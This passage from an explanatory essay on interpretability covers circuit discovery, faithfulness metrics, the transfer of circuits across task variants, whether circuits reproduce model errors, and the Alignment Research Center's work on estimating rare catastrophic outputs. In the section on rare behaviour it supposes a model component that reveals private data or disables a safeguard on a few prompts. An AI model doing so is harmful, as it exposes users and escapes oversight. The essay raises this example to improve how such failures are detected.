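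The experiment shows that a few replaced inputs can determine which circuit wins. It does not provide a better score, because the search made up to 50 attempts per pair to find restorations that favoured the circuit already known to have the higher Q.

Misrankings under resampling usually lead to only a small loss in Q. Where a prompt has one answer, Q comes from 300 runs (100 prompts with three sets of replacement values each), so a loss of one point is only three answers, and some of the misrankings may be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain the larger losses, though. Among the edited versions of the hand-made circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling lowered Q by at least five points. Misranking rates are higher under means and zeros partly because Q always uses resampling.

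A small lead in faithfulness is weak evidence that one ordering is better than another at a given length. Inspecting more components would not solve the problem, because the two circuits in each pair are the same size and the problem comes from the test itself. It probably affects short prefixes more than long ones, since short prefixes leave more of the model to be replaced.

### Several circuits for one mechanism

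A circuit that passes every test may be one of many that would pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines this with a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C", and must continue with "D". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

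The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. The researchers call this phantom specialisation, meaning that the model only appears to use different mechanisms for each band. Edges found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band also worked when the researchers inserted them into runs on another.

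As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In these models, the same tests did find different circuits with different functions, so they can detect real specialisation.

The study also found that circuits can get credit for connections they do not contain, because many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Keeping only the circuit's own connections lowered accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. In such cases, most of the performance came from connections outside the circuit.

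Having several valid sets of components is fine for someone who needs a set that is enough for the task, but it is a mistake to treat one of them as the only mechanism. Running the search several times and keeping the edges that recur gives a more stable core.

Part of the variation also comes from the scoring method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in an activation, even if most of that change happens at one stage of the path between prompts. Suppose an activation rises by 4 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 1, and then stays constant while the slope is 0. EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change at that stage and gives 4 × 1 + 0 = 4, which is the true effect if the activation contributes separately to the output.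 Across several models and tasks, circuits found from different prompt samples overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG.

### Circuits that fail on variants of the task

A circuit's score applies to the prompts in the test, and small changes to those prompts can lower it sharply. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges and tested it on related variants. They compared 136 pairs across three models. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

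One task gives the model a list of objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Combining the variants in one dataset can hide the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B:

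| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores very well on both tasks, but it is mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits, so a reader would be wrong to take it for one mechanism. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping prompts with similar edge scores, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test them by checking how well each circuit works on the other groups.

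Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found circuits for individual verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They argue that because people can phrase a task in countless ways, a comprehensive circuit for it may be unattainable, and nobody can reliably predict how editing a circuit will affect the model's behavior on new phrasings. Training models to be sparse did not clearly solve the problem.

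Low overlap is weaker evidence than failed transfer, though, because the copying study found circuits with different edges but the same function. In the data from Rai and colleagues, overlap also did not distinguish pairs that transferred both ways (median 0.54) from pairs that transferred only one way (median 0.55). Counting pairs understates how often their circuits transferred. Each pair was tested in both directions, and circuits passed 172 of the 272 tests. A one-way failure may mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and something more.

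Faithfulness also varies widely from prompt to prompt, but Wu and colleagues consider this mostly harmless. If the model's output changes by 4 between two matched prompts and the circuit's changes by 3.6, the score is 0.9. If the changes are 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 5, although the circuit is again off by only 0.4. Extreme scores therefore often come from prompts where the model's output barely changes.

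### Circuits that get right what the model gets wrong

A circuit should reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes if it is to explain how the model behaves. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured the two separately. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. These are the results with means as replacement values:

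| Circuit | Correct answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Made by hand, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Only two names are possible, so the hand-made circuit gives the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong, but its faithfulness is still 0.956. A direct count of matching answers would also hide the problem, because the model makes so few errors that the circuit agrees with it on 98.8% of all prompts.

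The three automated methods were set to match the model's output probabilities, so the gap cannot be explained by objectives that favor correct answers. The rarity of errors cannot be the whole explanation either. For Gemma 2 on difficult school science questions, errors made up 38.4% of the prompts used to find the circuit, yet with 1% of the edges the circuit reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and only 54.4% of errors. On the task with names, giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search increased the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

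Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-made circuit was missing. They made 63 additions, each an attention head at a particular token position, and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of errors. Shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name, until it did equally well on correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

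Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence, which affects how strongly the model suppresses the repeated name. In 107 of the 137 newly explained errors, replacing the information from a word such as "bone" with that from "snack" made the circuit choose the right name again. The original circuit left out this influence on the model's choice, but the omission barely affected the average score.

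The main alternative explanation is that the model makes errors when it is close to choosing another answer, so any small difference between circuit and model can change the result. This explains some of the gaps. For Llama 3.1 on the same science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors. On the task with names, however, every circuit still showed a gap when errors were compared with equally close correct answers. Errors are not always harder to reproduce. One EAP-IG circuit for Python documentation reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers.

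A circuit that does not explain the model's errors is adequate for a researcher who only wants to explain how the model succeeds, but it is misleading when used to diagnose a failure. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the performance curve but plotting agreement against circuit size separately for correct answers and errors.

### Behaviour on one prompt in a hundred

Averages can hide large effects that occur on only a few prompts, and errors are one example. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the logit difference on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the others. Its average effect is 0.01, so it ranks below a component that adds 0.02 on every prompt. If 990 of a model's 1,000 components have larger average effects, it ranks 991st.

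If the average logit difference is 4 for the intact model and 0 for the emptied one, leaving this component out lowers faithfulness by 0.01 / 4, or 0.25%, which is too small to see on a chart of the performance curve. On the prompts where the component acts, however, it may determine the answer. If the model reveals private data or disables a safeguard on those prompts, the most important component for safety is near the end of the list.

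A researcher who knows which prompts matter can solve this without a longer explanation. The component's average effect on those prompts alone is 1.0, so it will probably rank near the top. One way to separate the prompts is by whether the answer was correct, as Zhang and colleagues did.

If nobody knows which prompts matter, even the complete list is little help, because it ranks the component 991st with a score of 0.01, which a reader could easily take for noise. The sample may also contain no relevant prompts. If a behaviour occurs on one prompt in a million, a test with 1,000 prompts has only a 0.1% chance of including it, so the component's measured effect will usually be exactly zero.

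### Full explanations written for algorithms

The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, wants explanations that could deal with such cases. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a model paired with a detector that flags catastrophic outputs. Developers would like to know how often the detector fires and to train the model to lower that rate. Estimating this rate by running the model on random inputs is very slow when catastrophes are rare.

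Knowing how the system works can make it possible to estimate the probability of a catastrophe with far fewer runs. Suppose the detector fires only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

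Average error is a poor test of understanding here, as it is for prefixes. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a lock that opens on exactly one combination. Guessing that every combination fails gives a tiny squared error and requires no knowledge of the lock.

The Center says it seeks "full, algorithmic understanding", while nearly all other interpretability research seeks "partial, human understanding". It expects neural networks to contain structures too complex for a person to fully understand. Its explanations would be written in a formal language and could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use them to estimate how the network behaves.

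The test of such an explanation is the accuracy of those estimates. Given the computing time for N runs of the model, the algorithm should satisfy

average squared error ≤ (variance of the model's output) / N,

which is the error expected from N random samples. It must reach its estimate by deduction from the model's structure, not by sampling. The explanation could pass trivially by stating the answer, so the Center requires accurate estimates for randomly chosen questions about the model. It hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit.

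This standard applies to the explanation as a whole. An algorithm can process a trillion entries, so the first twenty need not be useful by themselves, but leaving out an entry that rarely matters could ruin the estimate the explanation is meant to provide. A person who can inspect only twenty components needs those twenty to be useful by themselves and can do without entries that rarely matter. These uses therefore need different tests, and a good result on one is little evidence about the other.

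The Alignment Research Center's methods so far work only on simple networks. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of networks with random weights without running them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Using roughly as much computation as N samples, it could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. Sampling is useless for such rare events because they would probably never occur in N samples. However, the algorithm relies on the weights being random, and training can create patterns that it does not track.

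In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead the Center, writes that nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict from that how often it will solve a simple set of mathematics problems, and that there seems to be no hope of doing so soon. The plan assumes that every such behaviour has an explanation and that finding one is not much harder than training the model. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true, but gives the second a less than even chance. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

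A researcher who insisted on completeness would have no explanation of a large model to use, because no complete one exists yet. Even the best circuits and feature graphs leave out parts of the model or include error terms that nobody can interpret. Wang and colleagues' circuit still predicted a real weakness in GPT-2 small, despite failing their own test. This is a reason to use partial explanations, but not to assume that what they omit is harmless. The Center's programme is testing the alternative, and Christiano expects that, if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance this will become clear within six to twelve months.
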